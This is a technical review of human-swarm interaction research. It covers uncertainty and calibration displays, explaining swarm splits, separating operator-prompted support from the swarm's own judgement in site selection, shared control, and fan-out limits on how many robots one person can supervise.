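### How little testing there is on swarms

Very few experiments have tested uncertainty displays for swarms, and those described here do not isolate the effect of showing uncertainty. Nunnally and colleagues showed the spread of the headings together with other summaries. The likelihood bar by Bhagat Smith and colleagues came with detailed previews that the simpler display lacked. The fifteen computer scientists who used the confidence map by Divband Soorati and colleagues could see it in both conditions of the study.

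Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, varied the quality of the data itself. Operators trusted the system significantly more when the data were good, but their performance did not differ significantly. This is a reason to show operators when data are poor, though the study did not test whether a warning would help. Showing the uncertainty in a software agent's recommendations has improved operators' choices between plans, but a swarm has no plan to annotate.

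Researchers could easily design a direct test in which participants supervise the same swarm with and without an interval for missing reports. They would compare the participants' decisions when the reports were misleading, and could then add the age of the reports to see whether it helped further. Until someone runs such tests, the advice to use intervals, dots or sample paths for swarms is based mainly on studies of other forecasts.

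### Checking calibration

Displayed probabilities are calibrated if they match how often events happen, so about 80% of the events displayed at 80% should happen. To check calibration, the designer records each displayed probability with its outcome, groups similar probabilities, and compares each group's average probability with the share of its events that happened. The same method works for the confidence that language models state in their answers.

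Checking whether displayed probabilities match outcomes takes many decisions. If the interface shows an 80% chance of success for 50 decisions, and that figure is accurate, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 35 to 45 successes, so only a large error would stand out. Narrowing the margin from ten percentage points either side to five takes about 250 decisions. These must be separate decisions, because a forecast updated every second during one ten-minute choice gives 600 numbers but only one outcome to compare them with.

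Simulation can supply enough cases and can also test intervals, because the simulator records every robot's true state. For example, an engineer could generate 1,000 snapshots, hide the out-of-range robots in each and calculate a 95% interval for the level of support from the rest. If the interval contains the true level in only 70% of snapshots, the intervals are unreliable, and a likely cause is the bias towards robots near the hub.

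Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A display that always gave a 74% chance that a group would choose the best site would be well calibrated for the unaided drone groups, but it wouldn't help an operator decide which group to check. A better forecast might give 95% for half the groups and 53% for the rest, and be well calibrated for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. It is 0.19 for the constant forecast and 0.15 for the more specific one.

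Operator interventions make it harder to check whether forecasts are accurate. If the display gives a group an 80% chance of choosing a poor site and the operator steps in, the group may choose well, making the forecast look wrong even if it was right. Excluding these cases would bias the results, because operators step in when they expect trouble. The engineer can instead start a simulation from the state recorded at the time of each forecast and run it without further orders. But the simulator may make the same mistakes as the forecast, so the engineer still needs some trials in which real robots run without intervention.

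## Explaining why a swarm acts as it does

When a swarm splits in two, the operator needs to know why before deciding what to do. If the robots separated to get round an obstacle, the operator can leave them alone, but if their radios are failing, waiting could lose half the swarm. An interface may show the split, and even how likely the halves are to rejoin, without showing the cause. It can't explain the split by reporting a decision, because no robot decided to split the swarm.

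### Four reasons for one split

Suppose 40 drones fly east as a flock, each matching its heading to the average of its three nearest neighbours. They come to a radio mast. Twenty-two pass it on the north side and 18 on the south, and the two groups keep drifting apart. Four different statements could explain this:

| Kind of reason | Explanation of the split | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|
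| Rule | Each drone follows only its three nearest neighbours, so separated groups stop influencing each other | The control program |
| Triggering observation | Drone 17 detected the mast and turned left | Sensor logs |
| Chain of recruitment | Drones 4 and 9 followed drone 17, and others followed them | A record of who was following whom |
| Contrast | The swarm would probably have stayed together if the mast had not been there | A simulator and the starting state |

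The split lasts because each drone follows only its three nearest neighbours. Once those are all in its own group, nothing draws the groups back together. In *Biomimetic Algorithms for Coordinated Motion* (2015), eight real robots flocked when each followed three neighbours and broke into three clusters when each followed only one. With one neighbour, two robots that are nearest to each other copy only each other. But the researchers also chose starting positions that could produce clusters, so following one neighbour may not have been the only cause.

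A rule usually can't explain why a swarm split on one flight but not on another. *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents* (2020) describes 100 simulated trials of agents that had all learned to forage in the same way. In 72 trials the agents travelled as one swarm, and in 28 they split into two groups that went in opposite directions.

Some rules guarantee a particular outcome. The robots in *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) avoid collisions, avoid separating from the group and seek certain arrangements of neighbours. Those arrangements fit together in only one overall pattern, so the swarm ends up in it, although no robot has a description of it. If a swarm separates despite a similar proof that it cannot, the operator should suspect a fault.

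A triggering observation is often more useful to an operator than a rule because the operator can check it or act on it, but it may be only part of the cause. In another of the 2015 experiments, a "predator" robot drove slowly into a group of six, and one of the six turned to avoid it. The disturbance eventually broke the links between the robots, and the group split in two. But by then each robot was following only one neighbour, which had already made the group fragile.

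Recruitment is easiest to trace in a colony, where a drone changes its preference in a single meeting. A complete record would link every supporter of a site to a scout that found it unaided. In a flock, influence is spread out because each drone takes a third of its new heading from each of three neighbours. Along any one path, drone 17's turn contributes a ninth of a drone's new heading after two links and a twenty-seventh after three. Separate logs of what each drone did would not show these links. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), an analysis of the ethics of human-swarm teams in disasters, similarly warns that logs alone may not reveal distributed coordination or emergent behaviour.

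To test the contrast, the interface can rerun the flight in a simulator with and without the mast. Suppose the swarm splits in 80 of 100 flights with the mast and 20 of 100 without it. At most 20 of the 80 splits would have happened anyway, so the mast made the difference in at least 60 of them, or three-quarters. The mast is therefore the likely, but not certain, cause of the real split. It may explain why the swarm split instead of staying together, but a different contrast, such as why more drones went north than south, would need a different answer.

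The operator also needs to know whether a split is a problem. The robots in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) split and merged as part of their work, for example to push away an obstruction. In *Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving swarms with limited sensing* (2022), groups sometimes split without a plan but eventually rejoined, because all the robots were heading for the same bright area.

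### What swarm experts would ask

Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, surveyed 26 people with at least a year's experience of swarm robotics, most of them academics or doctoral students. The experts imagined a drone swarm looking for survivors of a hurricane and considered two problems: the swarm suddenly stops on its way, or it misses some of the casualties. They suggested explanations and wrote down the questions they would ask to find the cause. Naiseh and colleagues sorted the answers into six categories:

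| Category | Explanations | Questions | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | "What is the agreement percentage between agents?" |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | "Is it a collision-free route?" |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | "What is the synchronisation status between swarm agents?" |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | "What is the limitation of the swarm sensors?" |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | "Why a cluster c1 is assigned to task t1?" |
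| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | "How is the swarm size selected?" |

Many of the consensus questions are about the swarm's state rather than the reasons for it, so a display of each option's support would answer them. Other experts asked why the swarm took one route and not another, or what would happen if a cluster of robots did a different task. An interface needs a planner or a simulator to answer those questions.

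The counts show which reasons occurred to people who build or study swarms, and operators might ask about other things. The scenarios also involved planned routes and assigned tasks, which many swarms don't have.

The answers show how easily people can think of a reason for a swarm's behavior. One expert suggested that the swarm had stopped because the drones were charging their batteries, another because they were avoiding obstacles, and a third because the fast ones were waiting for the slow ones. All three explanations are plausible, and choosing between them would require data from the drones.

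Two of the three difficulties the experts described in generating explanations are that an operator who is reading may react too late in an emergency, and that complexity may grow with the size of the swarm. Several experts expected this growth to be exponential, but that is true of only some explanations. Counting the robots that support a site is easy in a swarm of any size. Explaining a split can be harder because any combination of robots might have caused it together, and 40 drones can form about a trillion combinations.

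The third difficulty is soundness, meaning whether the explanation is true of the swarm's state. Reports may be missing or out of date. One expert thought it might be better to hide an explanation that no longer matched the swarm, but that would leave the operator with no explanation. The interface could instead show when the explanation was last true.

Filtering may make explanations less burdensome and help with large swarms. *Human-agent Explainability* proposes software that selects which of the agents' explanations to pass on to the person. In a related experiment that Naiseh and colleagues describe, people preferred filtered explanations to a detailed one from every agent or to no explanation, and with filtering they trusted the swarm more and understood it better. But selecting among individual robots' explanations cannot explain swarm behavior that none of them accounts for.

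### Adding reasons and forecasts in layers

The SAT model from the first section has led to experiments that add information to a display one layer at a time. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews five studies of layered displays by the research groups of Mercado, Selkowitz, Stowers and Wright. In each study, the operator worked with a single robot or an agent that planned for a small team, not with a swarm.

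Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, gave participants a planning agent that recommended one of two plans for a set of unmanned vehicles. The basic display showed only the plans. The next added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, and the fullest also added uncertainties, such as not knowing how fog would affect speed. Bhaskara reports how often participants accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones:

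| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing the reasons improved both kinds of decision, while showing the uncertainty mainly helped people catch bad recommendations. Response time and workload did not differ significantly between the displays. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one.

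The value of such a display depends on how accurate the agent is. If the agent is right 80% of the time, people using the fullest display would choose correctly about 87% of the time, compared with 80% if they always accepted its advice. If the agent is right 95% of the time, they would choose correctly only 89% of the time and would do better to always accept its advice. These figures assume that people would reject good advice equally often from both agents, but they would probably learn to rely more on the better one.

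The other studies give a less consistent picture:

| Study | Operator's task | Effect of the added layers |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues (2015) | Choose routes for a team of soldiers | In one of two experiments, reasons saved fuel, but adding predictions lost some of the saving |
| Wright and colleagues (2016) | Accept or reject new routes for a convoy | Reasons reduced wrong acceptances, but adding the time of each report cancelled the gain |
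| Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) | Monitor a robot travelling with a squad | Predicted outcomes improved comprehension and projection, with no further gain from uncertainty |
| Stowers and colleagues (2016) | Choose between plans for unmanned vehicles | With all layers, people accepted good plans most often but found the display least usable (significance not reported) |

The convoy result complicates the previous section's advice to show the age of reports. The agent might recommend a new route because of dense fog, and the fullest display also showed when the agent had received that information. Participants had to work out for themselves what an hour-old report implied. A display could show this directly, for example by widening the uncertainty around an old report.

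Bhaskara interprets the squad-robot result as a sign that too much information can overwhelm people. That may be so, but comprehension and projection scores when the display showed uncertainty did not differ significantly from those with any other display, so we can't tell from the study whether showing uncertainty did harm.

The findings on trust conflict. Displaying uncertainty was associated with higher trust in Mercado's study but not in Selkowitz's, and in the convoy study trust was lowest when the display gave reasons without report times. The studies are also hard to compare because they put different information in the same level. Workload did not differ between displays in any of the three studies that measured it, and only one of the route-planning experiments found that extra information slowed people down.

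Higher trust does not necessarily mean better performance. Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that explanations aimed at perception improved performance, while those aimed at comprehension raised trust.

Applying these results to swarms requires care because the reasons in Mercado's study were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A planning agent can display the factors it used, but for the flock at the mast, software would have to reconstruct the reasons from whatever reports arrived, and would sometimes get them wrong. An operator who relied on these reasons as readily as Mercado's participants relied on theirs would sometimes be misled.

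### Detail and awareness with four drones

Several robots may also produce explanations at the same time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied this with four drones searching for a person. Each drone decides by itself when to fly lower because of mist, follow someone it has detected, or return home. Their behavior is much easier to explain than a flock's, because each action has a definite reason that can be found in a single drone.

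Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's first design used a box to show a drone's action, the reason for it, and operational details such as changes in altitude. Twenty-six students watched recordings of the design, and 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at once. The researchers then put a short note beside each drone on the map that paired the event with the drone's action. They added video frames to the larger box as evidence and showed it only when the drone's confidence was low.

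In a test of the new design, 78 crowd workers each watched one of five recordings lasting about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. In two of the recordings, two drones reported events at once and one was mistaken. With brief explanations, 64% of the crowd workers knew about both events and understood the drones' responses, compared with 48% with detailed explanations.

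Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that brief explanations are better when events coincide, but the evidence is weak. If the crowd workers were spread evenly, about 16 people saw each recording, so the gap amounts to two or three people and could easily be due to chance. Median workload was also similar, at 86.0 with brief explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones. In the recordings with a single event, the medians were 66.0 and 72.5. The number of events seems to have mattered more than the length of the explanations.

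Detailed explanations may have drawn attention to the less important event. With them, 87% of crowd workers noticed the report of mist, but only 25% noticed that another drone had switched from searching to tracking a person, which matters more in a rescue. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore recommend giving priority to explanations of actions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission.

Participants also tended to believe the drones. When one drone mistook an object for a person, crowd workers answered 23% of the questions about the situation correctly, compared with 62.5% when a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also accepted the false detection. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions despite evidence against them. But they didn't test participants without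 explanations, so the study shows only that the explanations did not prevent these mistakes.

The video could have revealed the errors. When only one drone reported an event, more than 80% of crowd workers checked its video or said they wanted to. In the recordings where two drones reported events and one was wrong, only about 20% looked at both videos. Putting the evidence in the explanation makes checking easier, but the new design did this only when confidence was low. In the recording with brief explanations, both drones were confident and one was wrong, which is when an operator most needs to see the evidence.

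Finding an error is of little use if the operator cannot correct it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* uses the term "transparency fallacy" for dashboards that show reasons and confidence scores but give operators no real means to verify or contest a decision. The participants here only watched recordings, so the study could not test whether explanations helped people intervene. For the flock at the mast, the operator would need a way to mark the detected mast as false and see whether the drones changed course.

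### True descriptions and plausible stories

Language models could answer an operator's questions in ordinary sentences. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026), in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, expect chat and voice interfaces to let people ask about a swarm's collective state. They also warn that these models are not usually trained to reason about how individual behaviour produces group behaviour, and that information may become inconsistent when a swarm divides. After the split at the mast, a model on a northern drone might have no recent data about the southern group but still describe it fluently.

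Most systems so far translate human language into swarm actions, rather than explaining the swarm's actions to people. *CommandSwarm* (2026) turns commands into behaviour trees, a type of control program, and *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) turns an operator's intention into a plan for the swarm.

*SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) turns keywords into suggested commands, and its robots send back messages about what they have executed. Those messages come from the robots' actual state, but the evaluation did not test whether the system's statements were true. The evaluation scores depend largely on how many words a command shares with the user's keywords, and a formula assigns the level of user satisfaction. In the results, the module that identifies the user's intent returned "Patrol mode activated" for "run right",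 and the recorded comment was "good". Eumi and colleagues leave large user studies to future work.

Some systems use real data but do not explain behaviour. In *Language-Based Swarm Perception* (2026), robots identify people by exchanging written descriptions of them instead of lists of numbers, so an operator can read and search what the swarm has seen. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), people check a language model's plans, and a diagram of the mission's steps then shows its progress. An experiment with 18 volunteers tested whether this system reduced workload. The diagram can explain a drone's action by its place in the plan, but it cannot explain behaviour that does not follow a plan, such as a flock splitting at a mast.

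Language models control drones more reliably when they have access to live data. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested six models on four missions. The models read the drones' state and sent commands through tools with fixed formats, and the paper concludes that this connection was essential for reliable long missions. A model would presumably need the same connection to describe a swarm accurately, but the paper did not evaluate explanations.

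AXIS, presented in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to computing a reason. A user asks why a vehicle acted as it did. A language model receives a record of what happened and queries a simulator about changes to the scene, such as removing another vehicle or making a vehicle turn at a particular moment. The simulator runs the changed scene and returns the result as text. The model drafts an explanation, may send more queries over several rounds, and then writes a final answer using the record and all the simulation results.

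Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, each with up to five vehicles. A separate language model rated the explanations and used them to predict the vehicles' goals and next actions. AXIS raised perceived correctness by at least 7.7% for every model, and goal prediction accuracy by 23% for four of the five. The prediction test is more convincing than the ratings, because a false explanation may be rated correct if it sounds plausible. However, a false explanation can still lead to an accurate prediction, and the test doesn't show whether human operators would benefit.

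AXIS would face two further problems with the flock. First, one rerun is not enough when chance affects the outcome, so removing each of the 40 drones in turn, with 100 runs each, would take 4,000 runs. Second, one drone may do what another would have done anyway. If drone 18 would have turned at the mast without drone 17, removing drone 17 changes nothing, and the test would wrongly rule out drone 17 as a cause. Removing every possible pair, again with 100 runs each, would take another 78,000 runs.

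The language model may misreport the simulations even if they are sound. *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with an ontology, a formal description of facts and how they relate, to keep explanations accurate and natural. The paper covers human-robot collaboration, not swarms, but an interface for the flock could apply the same idea by computing the group sizes, the time of the split and the simulation results itself, and using the model only for the wording.

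Researchers could test such descriptions on simulated swarm splits with known causes. They would put a mast in the way in some flights and cut the radio links in others, then check each description against the actual cause. They could also give the language model the log of a different flight. If the description stayed the same, it could not have come from the data.

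## Telling the swarm's judgement from the operator's influence

A group may favour a site simply because the operator told it to. In the drone task, operators could add supporters to any site within a group's range. Both displays counted these drones together with those that had found the site themselves or followed another drone there. An operator who sees support rising may therefore be seeing the effect of their own commands.

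### Three commands

Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, describe the commands, which Roundtree and colleagues used with both displays:

| Command | Effect | When the operator can give it | Effect of repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Ten uncommitted drones (5% of the group) start to favour the site | The site is within the group's range | Ten more drones each time |
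| Abandon | Drones in the hub that favour the site become uncommitted, and the group ignores the site from then on | At least two drones favour the site | None |
| Decide | Two drones commit to the site and convert others they meet | At least 30% of the group favours the site | Not possible, because the group accepts no more commands |

Drones receive commands only inside the hub, so an "investigate" command can take a while to reach ten of them. An on-screen log marks the command as finished once ten drones have acknowledged it. Cody and colleagues suspect that participants overlooked the log and repeated commands because they saw no immediate change in the group. Each unnecessary repeat of "investigate" adds ten more supporters.

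### How six commands make a quorum

Six "investigate" commands move 60 drones, which is exactly 30% of the group. If none drops out, the operator has produced a quorum without any drone persuading another. The site gains its blue outline, "decide" becomes available, and the support figure is the same as if 60 drones had come to favour the site unprompted. This is an inference from the task's settings; the experiments did not measure it. A site appears on the map once one drone has found it and returned, so the quorum could depend on a single independent visit.

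A group that is already close to its quorum needs less influence from the operator to reach it. In the first section's example, 52 drones favour site 12, and one command raises this to 62. The operator then sees a group that has reached its quorum, although it would still be eight drones short without the command.

Each drone detects a quorum when the last 15 messages it received all came from supporters of the same site, rather than by counting supporters. Support for rival sites can therefore delay the group's own commitment beyond the sixtieth supporter, whereas the operator's "decide" command needs only 30% support.

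When the decision model left the consensus to participants, they came close to building whole quorums themselves. They gave an average of 1.07 "investigate" commands a minute, and decisions took an average of 5.3 minutes, so each decision involved nearly six commands, or 57 drones. The same calculation gives about two commands, or 19 drones, for the model that could decide by itself. These estimates are imprecise because they multiply averages, but they suggest that operators often supplied a substantial part of the support they saw, even when the group did not need it.

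### How far reassessment corrects the count

Prompted drones may drop their new preference, because they reassess the site like any other supporters. In the original version of the decision model, the chance of dropping a site is proportional to 1/v, where v is the site's value on a scale from 0 to 1. A site worth 0.7 therefore loses supporters about 1.4 times as fast as one worth 1.0.

Numbers can outweigh this. If Nᵢ of a group's N drones favour site i, the probability that they recruit an uncommitted drone is

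Pᵢ = vᵢNᵢ / N

Suppose the operator has prompted 60 drones to favour a site worth 0.7, while 20 drones favour a site worth 1.0 without prompting. The probability of recruitment is 0.7 × 60/200 = 0.21 for the poorer site and 1.0 × 20/200 = 0.10 for the better one. The better site would need 42 supporters to recruit at the same rate as the poorer one. Supporters of one site can also cause supporters of the other to abandon their preference, with the same probabilities.

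Reassessment and recruitment protect the group against a very bad suggestion. If the prompted site has a value of 0.2, its probability falls to 0.06, below its rival's. But the sites in these experiments had values between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a few mistaken commands could give a mediocre site a lead that the drones would struggle to reverse.

### Showing prompted support separately

The display could divide each site's support into independent and prompted. Each drone would carry a tag recording how it came to favour the site, and would pass the tag to any drone it recruited. Suppose the operator orders 60 drones to investigate site 12, and 15 drop the site after reassessing it. The other 45 recruit 12 more. Another five drones find the site unaided and recruit four. The total is 66 drones, or 33%, which is enough for a quorum. The divided display would show 9 independent supporters and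 57 prompted ones.

Prompted drones, like recruited ones, still add evidence when they take new measurements of the site. Here 45 of 60 kept their preference after a visit, and the interface could compare that share with the usual share for a good site. "Investigate" is therefore a good way to assess a site, as long as the operator does not mistake the resulting support for the group's own preference.

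Tags would miss some of the operator's influence. If the operator abandons site 9, its 18 supporters become uncommitted, and an independent supporter of site 12 may then recruit them. The display would count them as independent, even though the command made them available. The interface could capture such effects by rerunning the decision in a simulator without the operator's commands.

The existing log is a poor substitute. An operator could count its "investigate" commands, but couldn't see how many drones have since dropped out or which others they recruited. The log also deletes a group's commands once the group reaches a decision, which is when a reviewer would want to see them.

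### The case for shared control

Distinguishing the swarm's judgement from the operator's influence matters most when the operator is wrong. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) argue in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* that giving one person full central control undoes a swarm's main advantage, its robustness, because that person becomes a single point of failure. The risk is greatest when the operator has poor information or cannot attend to the whole mission.

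One proposal is shared control, in which the swarm treats the operator's input as one more piece of information and acts on it according to its own rules. The proposed interface lets an operator place virtual beacons that attract or repel exploring robots. The operator's influence is limited because robots sometimes ignore a beacon, each beacon expires, and the operator has to wait before placing another. These limits prevent a distracted operator from leaving the swarm stuck, and a mistaken operator can keep misdirecting it only by placing more beacons.

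The operator may also know something the swarm cannot sense. Crandall and colleagues give the example of a warning that the area around the hub will soon be dangerous. The robots detect no threat, and the best site they can find may lie inside the danger zone. The operator places a beacon outside the zone. The swarm may still choose the dangerous site if the beacon is too weak, but if it is too strong, the swarm settles for a poor site beside the beacon and never finds a better safe one farther away.

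In this case, a display of independent support would show strong agreement on the wrong site. The operator should overrule the swarm, and the display would only make that clear. In the drone task, "abandon" is better for this than "investigate" because it removes a site from consideration without creating support for another. A designer could leave "abandon" unrestricted and limit "investigate", for example by letting prompted drones and their recruits make up at most 40 of the 60 supporters in a quorum. The rest would have to come from independent discoveries.

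A swarm can also need help in environments its designers did not plan for. Crandall and colleagues simulated 100 robots choosing a site in ten environments. In eight of them, on average, at least 58% of the robots committed to the best site. In the other two, fewer than 9% did, because an adequate site lay close to the hub and the best one was further away, near traps and obstacles. Crandall and colleagues expect fault tolerance to fall as the operator's influence rises, but they only sketch possible curves and do not measure the relationship.

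### How much influence helps

Ashcraft and colleagues tested this trade-off with 100 simulated robots and three levels of influence. Operators could use up to eight beacons at a time, one beacon, or one beacon with a software limiter. The limiter let only one to five robots respond to a beacon in a given direction until robots sent that way had returned. The operator's map was accurate, lacked some sites (always including the best one), or showed the wrong values for most or all sites.

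Two simulated operators tried every combination 30 times. The stubborn one kept placing beacons on the best site shown on its original map. The other updated its map from the robots' reports and then backed the best site it knew of. Thirty-six people then did three trials each, which gave 12 trials per combination. The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site:

| Operator | Influence | Accurate map | Missing sites | Wrong values |
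|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn program | Eight beacons | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | One beacon | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| | One, with limiter | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| Updating program | Eight beacons | 67% | 37% | 33% |
| | One beacon | 73% | 20% | 33% |
| | One, with limiter | 93% | 37% | 60% |
| People | Eight beacons | 50% | 67% | 92% |
| | One beacon | 92% | 33% | 58% |
| | One, with limiter | 75% | 33% | 42% |

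Without an operator, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of runs. The stubborn program was a single point of failure: it raised the success rate to 100% when its map was right and cut it almost to zero when the map was wrong. The limiter prevented most of that drop and lowered the success rate very little when the map was accurate.

People did not behave like either program. With a bad map, they did best when they could have eight beacons at a time, apparently because they used them to explore and to check the map's values. They placed about 20 beacons a minute with this limit, compared with five when limited to one at a time. More influence therefore helped them learn from the swarm as well as direct it.

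With an accurate map, people using eight beacons succeeded in only six of 12 trials. In four of the six failures, the swarm did not settle on any site within the time limit of about 16 minutes. Constant beacons can keep robots from agreeing, much as an early command can disturb a flock that is still settling. The updating program had the same problem, and with an accurate map and no limiter, it failed only when the swarm never settled. With the limiter, people did not have enough influence to move a swarm that was split between two similar sites toward either one.

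Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that low influence is better with good information and high influence with poor information. The effect of influence depended significantly on the quality of the map (p = 0.024). But when the map was the same, one beacon and eight did not differ significantly, and the only significant difference between levels of influence was that eight beacons beat the limiter when the values were wrong. Each combination had only 12 trials.

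The study more strongly supports the narrower conclusion that designers shouldn't rely only on simulated operators when choosing limits on influence. The limiter had the best overall score with both simulated operators and the worst with people.

### A swarm that needs less correction

A better decision model can also reduce the need for influence. Cody and colleagues compared the original model, which favours nearby sites, with the bias-reducing model that Roundtree and colleagues later used. The newer model delays supporters of nearby sites and multiplies each site's recruitment rate by the site's distance divided by the minimum site distance. If that minimum is 150 metres, supporters of a site 350 metres away try to recruit about 2.3 times as often as they otherwise would.

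The same 28 people who provided the data for the abstract display supervised four groups with each model and also used the operator-led model. Cody and colleagues also ran the first two models without an operator. A decision was hard if the best site was further away than poorer ones.

| Model | Decisions | Best site chosen, no operator | Best site chosen, with operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Easy | 70.5% | 95.3% |
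| Original | Hard | 6.8% | 56.3% |
| Bias-reducing | Easy | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Bias-reducing | Hard | 64.0% | 81.4% |
| Operator-led | Easy | Not applicable | 95.9% |
| Operator-led | Hard | Not applicable | 88.5% |

The published version of the study, *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021), reports that on hard decisions the newer, bias-reducing model was 57% more accurate without an operator and 25% more accurate with one. Both figures are differences in percentage points (64.0 − 6.8 and 81.4 − 56.3). In relative terms, the model was right more than nine times as often without an operator and about 45% more often with one.

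Whether the bias-reducing model needed less operator influence depends on how influence is measured. Participants gave slightly more commands per minute with it (0.66) than with the original model (0.57), but they made fewer overrides, which Cody and colleagues define as abandoning a site that at least 10% of the group already supported. Participants did this 2.2 times per 12 decisions with the bias-reducing model and 4.8 times with the original.

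Even this measure mixes the swarm's judgement with the operator's. Participants made an average of 5.0 "overrides" with the operator-led model, although groups using that model could not form a preference by recruitment. Participants had probably asked earlier for much of the support they cancelled, so they were changing their own minds.

Cody and colleagues also found that success on hard decisions rose with the number of commands in the original model (r = 0.58) but not in the bias-reducing model. They take this as a sign that the bias-reducing model tolerates differences in how operators behave. That may be true, but the missing correlation is weak evidence for it. If participants gave more commands when a group was going wrong, the correlation could vanish even though the commands helped. Operators did raise the bias-reducing model's accuracy on hard decisions by 17 points and shortened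 those decisions from 5.8 minutes to 4.7.

The operator-led model scored highest on hard decisions, though not significantly higher than the bias-reducing model, and it took about a minute and a half longer. Participants had the most practice by the time they used it, and they also had good information, because the screen showed values that the drones had measured with an error of about 10%. An operator who builds the whole quorum will do well under those conditions. With a wrong map, the same operator could steer all four groups to poor sites, and a display of total support would still show four groups in agreement.

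## How well one person can supervise many robots

While an operator builds up support for a site in one group, the other three groups carry on without supervision. The number of robots one person can control effectively, which researchers call the fan-out, therefore depends on how much attention each robot needs and how long it can operate without any.

### Fan-out and its formula

Olsen and Goodrich proposed estimating fan-out from two durations. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator takes to understand a robot's situation, choose an order and give it. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can then work before its expected performance falls below an acceptable level. Each robot needs attention once every NT + IT seconds, and each visit takes IT seconds, so

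fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If an order takes 15 seconds (the interaction time, IT) and a robot can then work alone for 60 seconds (the neglect time, NT), one person can handle five robots. This number is called the fan-out. It assumes that the operator always moves straight to the next robot that needs help. In practice, robots wait because the operator is busy or hasn't noticed them. A later version of the formula adds this wait time (WT) to the interaction time, giving NT/(IT + WT) + 1. With an average wait of ten seconds, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.4.

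*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared both formulas with how people performed. Twelve people sent two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to collect objects. They had eight minutes, and lost any robot still inside at the end. Teams of six or eight robots reached deeper into the maze than teams of two, but collected only about three more objects and lost more robots. The best team size was between four and six.

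Neither formula predicted this reliably. The simple one gave a higher fan-out when the researchers measured larger teams, because neglect time rose steeply with team size. People with two robots kept interrupting them to correct their routes, while people with eight let them finish. Adding wait times made the predictions more consistent but too low. Neglect time depends on how busy the operator is as well as on the robot, so an engineer cannot measure it in a small team and apply it to a large one.

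As the team grew, people also became worse at choosing which robot to help next, even though the interface flagged robots that had finished a task. A warning beside each robot shows which ones need help but not which need it most urgently.

### One command for many robots

The formula assumes that each robot has its own task and needs its own orders, which isn't true when the operator commands a whole group at once. Suppose a 15-second order keeps a group busy for a minute. The operator can then handle five groups, which means 200 robots if each group has 40 and 2,000 if each has 400. The fan-out in robots therefore depends mainly on the group size the designer chose. The formula also assumes that neglect eventually does harm, but a swarm that is still settling may do better if the operator leaves it alone.

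*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of group commands developed for OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The operator sketches a command, such as an overhead scan, and software divides the area and assigns vehicles to the parts. Taranta and colleagues expected direct control to be impractical because earlier work had put its limit at eight to twelve robots. Direct control can be even harder when a task needs close coordination. If an operator is steering two vehicles that are pushing the same box, correcting one may require correcting the other, so effort can grow faster than the number of robots.

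Even with group commands, the operator still has to deal with individual robots that fail. Suppose each robot runs for an hour on average before it gets stuck, and the operator needs 15 seconds to free it. With 100 robots, this takes about 40% of the operator's time. The fan-out formula still applies to these failures. With a neglect time of 3,600 seconds, it gives a limit of 241 robots, at which point freeing stuck robots takes all of the operator's time. A large swarm therefore needs either very reliable robots or someone else to deal with the failures.

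### What "scale-invariant" control claims

A scale-invariant command is the same whatever the number of robots. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a system in which the operator draws on a map, marking areas to explore in blue and areas to avoid in green. Each robot receives the drawing and plans its own path. The robots share estimates of where the swarm has been, and aim to make the time the swarm spends in each area proportional to the area's weight.

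If a park has half the total weight in the operator's drawing, the robots should spend about half their combined time there, whether there are ten of them or fifty. The operator does not have to redraw anything when robots fail or join. The drawing stays in force until the operator changes it, which leaves time for other work.

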